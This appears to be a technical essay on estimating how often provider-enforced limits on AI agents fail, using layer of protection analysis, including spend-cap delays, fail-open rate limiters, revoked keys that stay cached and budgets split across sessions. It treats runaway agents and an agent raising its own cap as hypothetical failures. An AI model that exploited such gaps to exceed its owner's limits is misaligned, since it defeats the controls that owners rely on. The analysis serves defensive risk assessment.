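# Estimating how often provider-enforced limits fail, for use in layer of protection analysis

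## Layer of protection analysis and where its failure figures normally come from

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen despite the safeguards against it. An analyst picks one kind of accident, estimates how many times a year something happens that could cause it, and multiplies that number by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. Chemical companies developed the method in the 1990s, largely to decide which hazards called for an automatic shutdown system, and it spread after a textbook appeared in 2001. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) write in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that engineers have probably done several million such analyses. Bridges and Dowell were the textbook's principal authors.

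The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as calling web services, renting computers or paying invoices. When an agent goes wrong, a provider-enforced limit often stops it. This is a restriction that an outside company applies on its own systems, where the agent's code cannot change it. For example, a cloud platform refuses further work once an account reaches its spend cap, and a bank declines a payment above a card's limit. A web service's programming interface (API) rejects a request to delete a database because the agent's key does not permit deletion. An analyst who wants to count such limits as safeguards needs a failure probability for each, but the limits have no safety rating and providers seldom report failures.

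### The arithmetic

Suppose an agent enters a runaway spending loop twice a year, perhaps by retrying a paid job that keeps failing. The account has a spend cap. Each loop is a demand on the cap, meaning an occasion when the cap needs to work. The chance that it does not work is its probability of failure on demand (PFD). With a PFD of 0.1, the agent causes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 losses a year, or one every five years. With a PFD of 0.01, the same agent causes 0.02 losses a year, or one every fifty years.

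With several safeguards the analyst multiplies again. In the notation of Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, slightly simplified, the frequency of the harmful event is

w(event) = w(start) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ …

where w(start) is how often the trouble begins and each p is the PFD of one safeguard. The analyst then compares the answer with a frequency that the company has decided it can live with. If the company will accept one such loss in twenty years (0.05 a year), a cap with a PFD of 0.1 falls short by a factor of four, and the company needs another safeguard that fails no more than one time in four. A cap with a PFD of 0.01 passes with room to spare. The decision to build or not to build something therefore hangs on a number that may have been a guess.

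One safeguard usually has to protect against several causes, and their frequencies add up. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, analysed a petrol tank that any of five faults could cause to overflow. The tank needed an extra safeguard with a PFD of about 0.017 when the worst fault was considered alone, but 0.0046, nearly four times stricter, when all five were considered together. The cap on the agent's account has to protect against a stolen key and a mistyped batch job as well as the runaway loop, so analysing the loop alone understates the risk.

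A spend cap also needs a definition of failure. A relief valve hardly needs one because it either opens or stays shut, but a $500 cap might stop spending at $500, $520 or $9,000. The size of the excess (the overshoot) matters more than whether spending exceeded the cap, so the analyst has to set in advance the largest loss at which the cap still counts as having worked (the tolerated loss). The PFD includes only dangerous failures, in which a forbidden action gets through. Blocking permitted work is a safe failure, which can be expensive but belongs in a different calculation.

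### What counts as an independent protection layer

Not every safeguard earns a place in the multiplication. LOPA gives credit only to an independent protection layer, a safeguard that can stop the event by itself and does not share causes of failure with the initiating event or with the other safeguards. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a draft of the tests from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries. The layer must cut the risk at least tenfold and be available at least 90% of the time. It must also have four qualities:

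- specificity: its designers meant it to prevent or soften one particular hazardous event;
- independence: it does not rely on the other layers;
- dependability: its design deals with both random breakdowns and built-in errors;
- auditability: people can check regularly that it still works.

Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, a long-standing member of one of the committees behind the standard, said in a 2025 podcast that practitioners now also expect security against tampering and control over changes.

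A provider's limit meets some of these criteria well and others badly. A spend cap is specific to overspending, whereas a rate limit meant to protect the provider's servers restrains the bill only incidentally. Security is good as long as the agent holds no credential that can raise its own cap. The customer has little control over changes, because the provider can alter its software whenever it likes. A spend alert only sends a message, so the protection layer is the person who reads it and acts. Bridges and colleagues allow an analyst to count any one work team only once in a scenario.

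Independence matters most, because the multiplication is wrong without it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper about legal safeguards for AI agents, multiplies the chances of an unlawful act slipping past each safeguard only where the safeguards fail independently, and for that reason it separates them across different mechanisms, models and organisations. If two layers each have a PFD of 0.1 and fail independently, both fail on one demand in a hundred. If a shared fault, called a common-cause failure, disables both on one demand in twenty, the true figure is at least 0.05. Where an analyst cannot rule out such a fault, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which maps the shared parts explicitly, while Bridges and colleagues hold that LOPA is unusable.

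Analysts also misjudge where a layer begins and ends. The PFD has to cover everything that could stop the layer from working, including human error. The standard example is a relief valve. According to Bridges and colleagues, several companies found that the valve itself had a PFD between 0.001 and 0.02, while the chance that somebody had left a block valve beside it closed, cutting it off, was about 0.01 to 0.04. This happened even where a tag marked the block valve as one to keep open. The committee then writing the industry guidance settled on 0.1 for the whole arrangement until a site could prove a lower figure. Similarly, an engineer may attach a spend cap to the wrong project, or raise it for a product launch and forget to lower it. A PFD for the provider's software alone would leave out these errors.

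### Four routes to a figure

Industrial plants get their PFDs in four main ways. The cheapest is to look one up. The draft annex that Frederickson reproduces has a table of typical values, among them these:

| Safeguard | Typical PFD |
|---|---|
| Control loop | 0.1 |
| Operator response to an alarm | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 |
| Trained person, no stress | 0.01 |
| Person under stress | 0.5 to 1.0 |

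Values like these are only as reliable as the experience behind them, and they change. The 2001 textbook gave 0.001 for a relief valve in its example table. The follow-up guidance raised this to 0.01 after industry data indicated that the higher figure was nearer the truth, so every analysis that had used the old value had overstated the valve's protection tenfold. Bridges and colleagues point out that the same valve also has quite different reliability in clean gas and in acid. Agreement between two tables is weak evidence for a value. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, warn that values are copied from one published source to another, and that an identical value in two places probably has a single origin.

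A plant can instead buy equipment built to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers grade a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 corresponds to a PFD between 0.1 and 0.01, SIL 2 to one between 0.01 and 0.001, and so on up to SIL 4. Part of this work is estimating statistically how often components break. Those statistics don't reveal systematic faults, which are errors in design or manufacture that recur whenever the same conditions do. An accredited third party therefore examines how the maker designs, builds and tests the product, according to *What is prior use justification* by exida, a company that sells this certification. Marszal regards "certified" as a loose term. He says in another episode of the Kenexis podcast that the equipment has to follow IEC 61508 but doesn't strictly need a certificate, though a buyer without one has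 to trust the vendor's word.

Equipment without this background may still qualify on its operating record. *Prior use*, from the industry body EEMUA, describes this as accepting existing devices where there is enough verifiable operating experience from very similar applications. The record has to be the user's own. Risknowlogy's *IEC 61511 Does NOT Require SIL-Certified Devices* uses this requirement to distinguish prior use from the route in which a manufacturer supplies field data and carries most of the burden of proof. Years of trouble-free use are not enough. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) sets out the minimum: a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe and dangerous failures, recorded hours in use, evidence that the application is clearly comparable, evidence about the manufacturer's quality management, and records of every firmware revision.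 Someone must also keep the data up to date and review it. The association calls these requirements very demanding and cautions users to read the clauses closely before they start.

The last route is to test the safeguard at intervals. A relief valve that has rusted shut looks exactly like one that works, so the plant takes it out periodically and tries it. This is a proof test, and it leads to the one formula in LOPA that an outsider needs. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures per year and T the time between tests in years. A failure is equally likely to come at any point between two tests, so on average the safeguard lies dead for half the interval, T/2, before anyone finds out. Multiplying the failures per year by the dead time that each one brings gives the fraction of the time for which the safeguard is out of action, and a demand that arrives at a random moment meets a dead safeguard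 with that probability:

PFD ≈ λT / 2

A valve that fails once in fifty years (λ = 0.02 per year) and is tested every year has a PFD of 0.01. Monthly testing would reduce it to about 0.0008. The approximation holds when λT is small, the failure rate is steady, the test reveals every dangerous failure and repair is immediate. It also requires the safeguard to stay the same between tests, a condition that analysts don't bother to state for a steel valve.

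### The ceiling of 0.1

Most plants already have a large control system that keeps temperatures and levels where they should be, so it makes sense to give it some credit for preventing accidents. Clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511, which Marszal goes through in the Kenexis podcast, lets analysts claim a risk reduction of at most 10 for an ordinary control system, or a PFD no lower than 0.1.

The ceiling follows partly from how the grades are defined. IEC (2017) sets SIL 1 as the lowest grade to which its standard applies, and SIL 1 starts at a PFD of 0.1. An engineer who claims a PFD of 0.05 for a control system is therefore claiming SIL 1 performance without doing the work SIL 1 requires. Marszal adds that most LOPA procedures had used the same factor of 10 since the early 1990s, so the ceiling is also a convention that the standard took over, and it does not measure how often control systems fail.

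Even with better evidence, the analyst cannot claim a PFD below 0.1. When a control system's failure is the possible cause of an incident, the same standard also bars the analyst from assuming a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or roughly 0.09 a year. A system that failed at exactly this rate and was tested yearly would have a PFD of about 0.04 by the formula above, but the analyst could still claim only 0.1. In Chambers's tank example, even an automatic shut-off that is independent of the level gauge gets 0.1, because its builders did not follow the standard.

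To claim the 0.1, the plant also has to document the function, test it often enough and show that it passes the other tests for an independent layer. Kenexis gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid in tubes, which can melt if the flow drops. Suppose that a fault in the control system's own flow loop causes the drop, that an alarm for hot tubes appears on the control system's screens, and that the control system also turns down the flame when flow is low. The control system then has three roles in one scenario. The standard allows only two, either the cause and one layer or, when the cause lies elsewhere, two layers. Marszal's fault tree calculations support the rule, provided that the two roles share nothing except the central processor. Two layers can then reach a combined risk reduction factor of 100 but not 1,000. He argues that a spare controller on standby does not help much,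 because it takes over only after the system detects that the main one has failed.

None of this formally governs a cloud company's billing system. IEC wrote the standard for chemicals, oil and gas, paper and similar industries, though its scope does mention asset protection as a possible use. A spend cap still closely resembles a plant's ordinary control system, because the provider builds it as part of the systems that run its business. The provider has not designed the cap to a functional safety standard, the cap has no assigned SIL, and the customer cannot inspect it. If an analyst may not claim better than 0.1 for a control system that the plant owns, documents and tests, it is hard to see why another company's billing software should get more credit.

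The rule about shared systems also applies here. A cap, a quota and a budget alert from one cloud provider probably share an account system and some usage data, so they probably aren't three independent layers. If an outage at that provider set off the agent's retry loop, the provider is also the cause, and only one of the three can count.

The analogy is imperfect. A large bank's card system handles more demands in a day than a plant's control loop does in its lifetime, and its true failure rate could be far below one in ten. But a particular cap might block nothing under the settings a customer has chosen, in which case 0.1 is much too optimistic. The ceiling is a sensible place to start because it limits how much an analyst may claim without good evidence.

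### Low demand and high demand

PFD suits safeguards that are rarely called on, but some agents reach their limits often. An agent on a tight daily budget may hit its cap every afternoon, and multiplying PFD by the number of demands then gives absurd answers. With a PFD of 0.01 and 365 demands a year, the result is 3.65 losses a year. Yet if the 0.01 came from yearly tests, the formula implies that the cap breaks only once in fifty years. If somebody repairs the cap after each breakdown, it can hardly cause more losses than it has breakdowns.

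The error comes from the dead time. PFD is calculated on the assumption that a broken safeguard goes unnoticed for months, but with daily demands the first loss comes within a day of the breakdown and reveals it. The frequency of losses therefore equals the frequency of dangerous failures, here 0.02 a year. Bridges and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a layer with a PFD of 0.01 and a yearly test faces ten demands a year. The usual calculation gives 0.1 accidents a year, while the correct one uses λ = 2 × PFD / T as the accident frequency and gives 0.02.

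The boundary between low-demand and high-demand mode is set at twice the test frequency, which agrees with the algebra. With D demands a year, a dangerous failure rate of λ per year and a test interval of T years, the low-demand calculation gives D × λT/2. This equals λ when D = 2/T and overstates the risk when D is higher. A runaway loop that happens twice a year, with a cap that the customer tests once a year, is exactly at this boundary. For high-demand mode, IEC provides a separate scale that uses dangerous failures over time instead of failures per demand.

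The correction assumes that a failed protection stays failed, as a broken valve does. A spend cap may instead fail through an accident of timing that can happen afresh on each attempt and lets through, say, one overspend in a hundred. Then 365 attempts a year would produce 3.65 losses, and an analyst using the high-demand formula would leave out nearly all of them. The right formula therefore depends on how the limit fails. In either case, if the limit is used daily, the agent's owner can count the failures per year directly and doesn't need a PFD.

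### How analysts justify their figures in practice

After a petrol tank at Buncefield, north of London, overflowed and exploded in December 2005, operators of similar sites submitted LOPA studies to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. Its laboratory examined 15 of them, seven in detail. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009, RR716) found that the most common fault across all 15 was relying on values from the tables in IEC 61511 without sufficient justification.

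Analysts usually assigned a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 to both the tank gauge and the operator's response to an alarm, taking the figures from the standard without supporting evidence. If either failure defeats the layer, the combined PFD is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Nine of the 15 studies include a layer with a PFD of 0.19. Nine sites with different gauges and crews are unlikely to have had the same reliability to two digits.

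When analysts departed from the tables, they often chose figures that made their systems look more reliable. Several claimed a PFD below 0.1 for systems with no safety rating. One study used a fault tree to estimate that its gauging system would fail in about 2 of every 10,000 demands. Chambers and colleagues rejected this figure as too low, holding that even a detailed calculation does not change what an analyst may claim for an unrated system. Many studies failed to show that their layers were independent, and often two layers seemed to share the same level sensor or controller. Only one study tested how much its conclusion depended on an assumed value.

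As a result, the failure figures for the protection layers multiply to 0.001 at one site and 0.19 at two others. That is a nearly 200-fold difference between tanks that all held flammable liquids and faced the same kind of accident. Some of it must reflect real differences in equipment. The reviewers worked only from the companies' documents, so a few of their complaints may concern poor write-ups more than poor analysis, but a reader still could not have told good figures from bad ones using those documents.

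After new guidance came out at the end of 2009, the regulator reviewed another round of studies and found many of the same problems. Chambers and Pearson describe an engineer who said that his company had a record of the error probabilities it had always used, but that he did not know where they came from. Other analysts applied the manufacturer's failure rate for a radar sensor to the entire gauging system, or used data from blowouts on offshore platforms to justify a low chance of ignition.

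Seventeen years after RR716, Bridges and colleagues, who originated the method, describe much the same problem. Analysts pick values from a list, and nobody validates that the particular safeguard achieves the value or maintains it so that it will. They say that anyone who uses a figure better than the published one should be able to defend it statistically and in writing. They also say that plants rarely log near misses. They would expect 20 to 100 reports for each actual loss but estimate that plants log about 2, which leaves too little data to check a PFD. They base these views on long experience with clients, not on a sample like the one behind RR716.

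They also say that any single factor in a LOPA is typically uncertain by a power of ten either way, so they would write a PFD as 10⁻² give or take one power of ten, and never as 0.008. The errors need not cancel when the factors are multiplied, because the same managers and maintenance crews affect all of them, and a site that is lax about one will be lax about the others. As a warning they cite nuclear power, where licensing calculations put the risk of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year. They count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years (eight, with three they say went unpublished), which makes the rate closer to one in a thousand. The comparison is rough, since it combines reactors of every design and country, but the gap would still be large if the estimate were well off. They conclude that no calculated risk below one in 10,000 per year is credible.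 The worked example in the draft annex from Frederickson, which mostly uses factors of 0.1, gives a result of one in a billion, far below that threshold.

Work on AI agents has begun to borrow figures in the same way. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes three layers of safety checks for agents based on language models and assigns them success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, using a care robot as its example. The paper describes these numbers as illustrative but empirically grounded. For the 0.95, it draws on another system's results, which include preventing every hazardous action in one set of experiments and over 90% of unsafe executions in another. The 0.95 therefore has more support than the engineer's inherited numbers, but it still comes from someone else's tests of a different system in a different setting.

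### Which routes are open to a provider's limit

No table covers spend caps, card limits or permission checks. The process industry built its lists from decades of shared plant data, and no equivalent collection of failures exists for cloud billing or API permissions. An analyst could borrow the 0.1 from the row for control loops. That figure is defensible as an upper limit on the protection claimed, but using it as an estimate of how often a spend cap fails would repeat exactly what RR716 criticised.

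Certification cannot be used to get a failure figure because these limits have no safety integrity level (SIL). A customer cannot obtain a SIL on the provider's behalf, because an assessor would need to see how the provider designs, tests and changes its enforcement software.

Prior use looks more promising, since a busy customer may have thousands of demands on record. The customer can log whether the cap held each time and separate dangerous failures from safe ones. But the 61508 Association's list of requirements includes revision records and evidence of the maker's quality management, which only the provider has. A year without failures might span four versions of the software. The customer's log is still useful evidence, but it cannot support a prior-use claim in the sense of the standard.

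The remaining source is testing, which customers can only partly use. A customer can deliberately try to spend past the cap or use a forbidden permission, but turning the result into a PFD is harder. The formula requires a failure rate, which a handful of passed tests does not supply, and a safeguard that stays the same between tests. A provider can change its enforcement software the day after a test without telling anyone, so a pass supports the figure only until the next change, and the customer usually does not know when that happens.

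## How a provider's limit fails when it is needed

Analysts have no table, certificate or complete operating record to consult, so they have to estimate how often a limit fails from the ways it can fail. Those depend on how the provider built the limit. Providers describe this in some detail, mostly in manuals for programmers.

### One request, step by step

When an agent sends a request to a paid web service, the provider's software identifies the caller, looks up the rule that applies, reads a counter of past use, decides whether to allow the request, and records the new use. A simple permission check doesn't involve the counter.

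Google publishes an interface that services on its cloud can use for this job. Identification usually starts from an API key, which the software traces to a project. *Billing*, a Google guide to its Gemini language models, explains that keys have no billing settings of their own and that all the keys in a project count toward the same cap. Agents in the same project therefore share a cap even if each has its own key.

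According to Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting*, a limit can be a default, an override by the service's operator or an override by the customer. The customer's override can only make the limit stricter, so if a customer's agent gained the customer's administrator rights, it could remove that override but could not exceed the operator's limit.

Before doing the work, the service also calls services.check to find out whether the key is valid, the project is active and billing is on. Google Cloud's *Method* page for this call recommends reusing each result for 60 seconds and warns that policy changes take about 60 seconds to spread. If an owner revokes a runaway agent's key, the key might therefore keep working for about two minutes, even if everything is working normally.

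A second call, services.allocateQuota, tries to add the new use to the counter and returns an error if the total would pass the limit. This combines reading, deciding and recording in one step, but Google recommends that each server make the call only about once a second for a given customer and type of use, and rely on caching and prediction between calls. A busy service on many servers is therefore always working from a slightly old count. This hardly matters for a limit on requests per minute, but how much it matters for a spending limit depends on how much an agent can spend before the count is updated.

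### Checking first and metering later

AgentCore payments, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered as a preview in 2026, lets an agent pay for data and web services from a digital wallet. The developer can set a budget for each session. When the agent requests something, the merchant's server replies with a price. According to AWS's *Technical deep dive* (2026), AgentCore payments then deducts the price from the remaining budget, attempts the payment, and either makes the deduction final or, if the payment failed, restores the deducted amount. If the budget cannot cover the price, the service refuses before it signs anything, according to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*.

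When an agent makes several payments at once, a spending limit can fail if the software pays before it sets the money aside. Suppose an agent with a $100 budget books a $70 flight and a $60 hotel at the same time. If the software reads the balance, pays, and only then records the payment, it checks both bookings against the full $100 and the agent spends $130. If it reserves the $70 for the flight first, only $30 is left for the hotel. AWS regards such collisions as normal under heavy load and claims that its reservations rule out overspending however many agents share a budget, but this is a seller's description of a design and gives no failure rate. Refunds could still cause errors. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, a system that treats a missing confirmation as a failed payment will return money to the budget that the agent has already spent.

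AWS also explicitly bars the role that creates sessions and budgets from making payments, so according to AWS, no single role can both raise a budget and spend it. This prevents an agent from raising its own budget, provided that the developer keeps the roles separate.

Google's spend caps for the Gemini API, by contrast, count the cost of a request only after Google has served the request. The owner of a project sets a monthly limit in dollars. Google adds the cost of each request to the month's total and blocks new requests once it detects that the total has reached the limit. When Google introduced these caps in March 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) gave the delay as about 10 minutes and said that users were responsible for anything they spent during it.

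Google charges for a model's answer by its length, which nobody knows until the model stops writing, so it meters each request afterward. It could reserve the highest possible price for each request and refund the difference, but it would then refuse some requests that would have fit under a project's cap.

A later version of the cap, in Google's general billing system, uses estimated costs to save time. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that the estimate uses list prices without discounts, so for customers with discounts it overstates spending, which is the safer error. For services without a quick estimate, the cap uses the ordinary cost figures, which usually arrive within a day but sometimes take longer.

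AWS advises customers to prefer the first design. Its *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends budgets for each cycle, task and day, with a check that runs before every call, outside the agent's own control loop. Customers can follow this advice in their own software, but they cannot change how a provider meters usage.

### Five ways to fail

A limit can let a forbidden action through because it is absent or misconfigured, because the action lies outside its scope, because its checking system has broken and fails open, because it works but wrongly permits the action, or because it acts too late. Write the probability of each, given that a demand has come, as p with a label. Then

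PFD ≤ p(absent) + p(scope) + p(open) + p(wrong) + p(late)

The sum of the five estimates is an upper bound because it counts a demand twice if two of the failures would each have let it through. The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, which is useful when nobody outside the provider can tell. It assumes that the list of failures is complete and none of the estimates is too low.

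As an invented example, let the five probabilities be 0.05, 0.02, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.03, which add up to 0.102. If the failures were independent, the exact answer would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.97, or about 0.099, so the bound is only slightly too high. Configuration, scope and speed account for 0.100 of the 0.102. The provider's checker contributes only 0.001, so spending months finding out how often it breaks would barely improve the estimate.

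Absence is easy to overlook because a limit can exist in a settings page and still do nothing. According to AWS's *Create a payment session*, the budget on a session is optional. In Google Cloud, an administrator may lift a cap by hand so that urgent work can continue, and the cap then stays disarmed for the rest of the month unless somebody raises its amount. Moving a project to another billing account deletes the cap, and unblocks the project if the cap was blocking it. The older caps in Google's AI Studio survive such a move, but Google resets the counted spending to zero. The owner can find out whether a cap is armed by looking, but has to look again after every change, because all these are ordinary administrative acts.

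A limit that is armed may still not cover the spending that occurs. Each Google Cloud spend cap covers one service in one project, and the company launched caps for only four services. A cap on the Gemini API does not stop an agent from running up a bill on Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs, or from using Gemini through a second project. Nor does it stop charges for storage and rented machines that are already running. The budget in AgentCore payments covers one session. If an application automatically opens a new session with a $10 budget for each task, and a fault makes it start 1,000 tasks, it can spend $10,000 without any session exceeding its limit.

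A working checker can still make wrong decisions, including the double booking above and those caused by plain bugs. Some wrong decisions occur even when each part behaves as designed. Envoy is an open-source program that companies place in front of their services to route and screen requests, and its *External Authorization* page warns of one such case. If a request matches a route for which the operator has switched off the permission check, the request passes. A later step can then make Envoy choose the route again, and the request may reach a protected address without being checked. Google Cloud's *Method* page for the quota call describes a milder case, a mode in which a request for more than the available quota succeeds and the balance goes below zero. This mode is sensible for recording use that has already happened, but a service that used it to decide whether to allow something would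 have no limit.

For a known customer and action, chance plays little part in configuration (whether the cap is armed) or scope (whether it covers a service such as Cloud Run). The analyst needs a probability only because the settings may change before the next demand or the next demand may take a different form. Lateness is similar.

### When a working cap is too slow

Take a cap of $500 and a tolerated loss of $1,000 in total spending. The provider needs 10 minutes to notice that spending has passed the cap. With a cap C, a spending rate r and a delay d, the total when the provider cuts the agent off is

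total = C + r × d

An agent that spends $20 a minute spends another $200 during the 10-minute delay after it reaches the $500 cap. It stops at $700, and the cap has worked. At $120 a minute, the agent spends another $1,200 and stops at $1,700, and the cap has failed even though every part of it worked as the provider described.

The threshold is (1,000 − 500) / 10, or $50 a minute. If the delay is exactly 10 minutes, the cap always works below that rate and always fails above it. An average failure rate would hide this. If nine runaway loops in ten spend $20 a minute and one spends $120, the cap fails on a tenth of demands, but that fraction reflects how fast the customer's agents spend, not how reliable the cap is. If the customer switched to a more expensive model or ran ten copies of the agent, every loop might exceed $50 a minute, and the probability of failure would rise from 0.1 to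 1 without any change at the provider. A thousand successful tests at $20 a minute would not have revealed the problem. This is a systematic fault, which the formula λT/2 does not account for.

Google Cloud suggests setting the budget slightly below the most the customer can spend. This works when spending is slow. But if the agent spends more than $100 a minute, no cap can keep the total within $1,000, because spending during the delay alone exceeds that amount. At $120 a minute, for example, it reaches $1,200. The customer would need a shorter delay or a limit on the speed of spending.

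Real spending rates can be well below that. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported charges growing by $200 in 20 minutes, or $10 a minute. The example cap would have stopped the charges at $600. A cap that relies on ordinary cost figures can take a full day to act, and in that time an agent spending $20 a minute would add $28,800.

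The simple formula is too optimistic, partly because the delay varies. Google puts the delay at up to around 10 minutes, which is an estimate rather than a guarantee. At $40 a minute with a $500 cap, a 10-minute delay brings the total loss to $900, and a 13-minute delay brings it to $1,020. When the total is close to the tolerated loss, whether the limit acts in time depends on chance, so the analyst needs p(late), the probability that the spending rate times the delay (r × d) exceeds the tolerated loss minus the cap.

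Work already under way also adds to the bill. Google Cloud lets requests in progress finish and charges for them, and it warns that batch jobs and agent sessions can run past a project's cap. If the agent spending $20 a minute has also submitted a $600 batch job that the meter has not yet counted, the total comes to $1,300.

A monthly reset can also double the loss. Google's caps lift automatically at the start of each month, and the count returns to zero. If the agent is still retrying, it resumes spending, and the $700 loss becomes $1,400. An analyst who assumes that a cap ends the event is therefore assuming that somebody reads the alert and switches the agent off before the first of the month.

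A limit on speed would help with most of this. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), an outside log of changes to Google's manuals, records that in June 2026 Google added a section on rate limits based on spending, which vary with an account's billing history. If such a limit held the example agent below $50 a minute, the $500 cap would work as intended. But the cap would then depend on the rate limit, so the two would form one protection layer. The PFD of that layer would have to include the chance that the rate limiter lets everything through.

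### Why rate limiters fail open

Many rate limiters are designed to let every request through when they fail. A rate limiter mainly protects the provider's servers from overload and shares their capacity among customers. Google Cloud reasons that most customers never reach their limits in normal operation, so a service should accept every request when its limiter is unavailable. Refusing all requests would turn a fault in a secondary system into an outage for every customer.

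Google Cloud says that services using its quota call must let requests through when the call returns a server error. Google also regularly injects a limited number of these errors so that services don't come to depend on the quota check. A few requests therefore go through unchecked even when nothing has gone wrong. This is harmless if the limit is meant to hold an agent to about 1,000 requests a minute, but if it is meant to stop one particular request, such as an order for a thousand machines, a single missed check is enough to cause the accident.

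The payments company Stripe followed the same principle. Its engineer Tarjan, in *Scaling your API with rate limiters*, advised programmers to catch errors at every level, so that neither a bug in the limiter nor the loss of its counter database would affect customers' requests. Stripe's main limiter rejected millions of requests in the month he wrote, many of them from customers' test scripts that had accidentally sent too many, so it must have worked on most days. He also recommended a switch that lets staff turn a limiter off when it blocks the wrong traffic, and a trial period in which a new limiter only records what it would have blocked. While a limiter is switched off or on trial, the published limit stops nothing, which belongs under p(absent) even though the customer did nothing wrong.

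With Envoy's default settings, a short delay is enough to make a rate limit fail. Envoy's rate-limit filter queries a separate service to check whether a request is within the limit. According to Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)*, the filter waits 20 milliseconds by default, and if no answer comes it lets the request through unless the operator has changed a setting named failure_mode_deny. A flood of requests from a runaway agent could itself slow the service past 20 milliseconds, so the limiter would fail because of the event it was meant to control. Operators can also set the filter to refuse only some requests during a fault. If it refuses half, so that each attempt has an even chance, an agent that retries will get about 97% of its requests through within five tries. Envoy's *Rate limit* describes a counter of the requests that passed because of an error. An operator who keeps the records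 could use it to calculate how often the limiter fails open, but a customer has no access to it.

Permission checks fail closed more often than rate limits do. Envoy's authorization filter, for example, refuses a request if the authorization service doesn't answer, unless the operator has set it to let such requests through. The difference arises because admitting an unauthorized user for ten minutes may expose data that nobody can get back, while losing a rate limit for ten minutes usually takes up some of the provider's server capacity.

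The rule has exceptions, because failing closed can cause outages. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, can consult an outside checker before it accepts a change. If the checker fails, Kubernetes rejects the change by default, according to Outshift by Cisco. iximiuz Labs recounts an outage that resulted from this default. An automatic repair restarted the machines running a checker. Kubernetes could not reach the checker, so it refused every change that needed checking, including those needed to restart the checker. Gatekeeper, a policy checker for Kubernetes, has the opposite default. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes how changes go through unchecked when the checker is down and a later audit is expected to find any that broke the rules, which would be too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

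Google's services.check falls between the two. If the checking system returns errors, Google Cloud tells services to keep using their stored answers for much longer than the usual 60 seconds. Customers in good standing notice nothing, but an agent whose owner revoked its key just before the fault may stay authorised until the fault ends.

Spend caps can fail open or closed, depending on their design. A cap that checks before each payment tends to fail closed, because no payment goes through without a reservation, unless a programmer has added an exception for errors. A cap that meters usage afterward tends to fail open, even though nobody chose that behavior. If usage data stops arriving, the recorded total stops rising, and an agent that is still spending looks the same as an idle one. The cap doesn't trigger, and no error is reported unless the provider has built an alarm for missing data.

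A short fault in the metering may not matter. In the example with $20 a minute, the total exceeds the tolerated loss of $1,000 only after the agent has run for more than 25 minutes past the cap. The normal delay accounts for 10 of those minutes, so a fault that adds less than 15 keeps the total within the tolerated loss. When estimating p(open) for a spend cap, the analyst should therefore count only the longer faults. For a permission check that fails open, the analyst has to count every fault, even one that skips a single request.

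The share of the year a checker is down is also a poor guide to p(open) if faults and demands tend to coincide. A checker that is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year, gives a p(open) of 0.001 when demands arrive at random. But a provider outage is a common reason for an agent to start retrying, and it may also disable the checker. Service Control, the Google system behind both of the calls described above, was central to the company's outage in June 2025. If one runaway loop in fifty starts during an outage that also leaves the limit open, p(open) is at least 0.02, twenty times the estimate based on downtime.

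## What service agreements and product documentation reveal

To estimate p(open), the chance that a broken checking system lets everything through, an analyst needs to know how often the provider's systems break. The easiest figure to find is in the service-level agreement (SLA), a contractual promise about availability that the provider usually backs with bill credits. Availability and PFD measure different things, so an analyst cannot treat a promise of 99.9% availability as a PFD of 0.001.

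### What three agreements promise

AWS promises 99.95% monthly uptime for API Gateway, which receives requests and passes them on to a company's own web services (*Amazon API Gateway Service Level Agreement*, 2022). Microsoft (2025) promises 99.9% for the language models it sells through Azure AI Foundry. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets the figure at 99.5% for Gemini models, or 95% for those that Google designates for shorter availability. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 99.9% uptime allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, an unavailability of 0.001.

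| Service | Promised uptime | Unavailability | Minutes in 30 days | Credit, as a share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS API Gateway | 99.95% | 0.0005 | 21.6 | 10%, 25% or 100% |
| Azure AI Foundry Models | 99.9% | 0.001 | 43.2 | 10% or 25% |
| Gemini on Agent Platform | 99.5% | 0.005 | 216 | 10%, 25% or 50% |

The Microsoft terms come from the December 2025 edition. Microsoft's download page, *Service Level Agreements (SLA) for Online Services*, lists a September 2026 edition, so anyone who needs the exact figures should check them there.

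Converting an uptime percentage to minutes of downtime gives only a rough figure, because each company defines downtime differently. Microsoft averages the share of requests that fail in each minute over the month, so 99.9% could mean 43.2 minutes of total failure or one request in a thousand failing all month. Google counts a minute as down only if more than 5% of valid requests return a server error and this lasts for at least five consecutive minutes. Under that rule, a service that failed completely for four minutes of every hour would be down for 48 hours a month and still count as 100% available.

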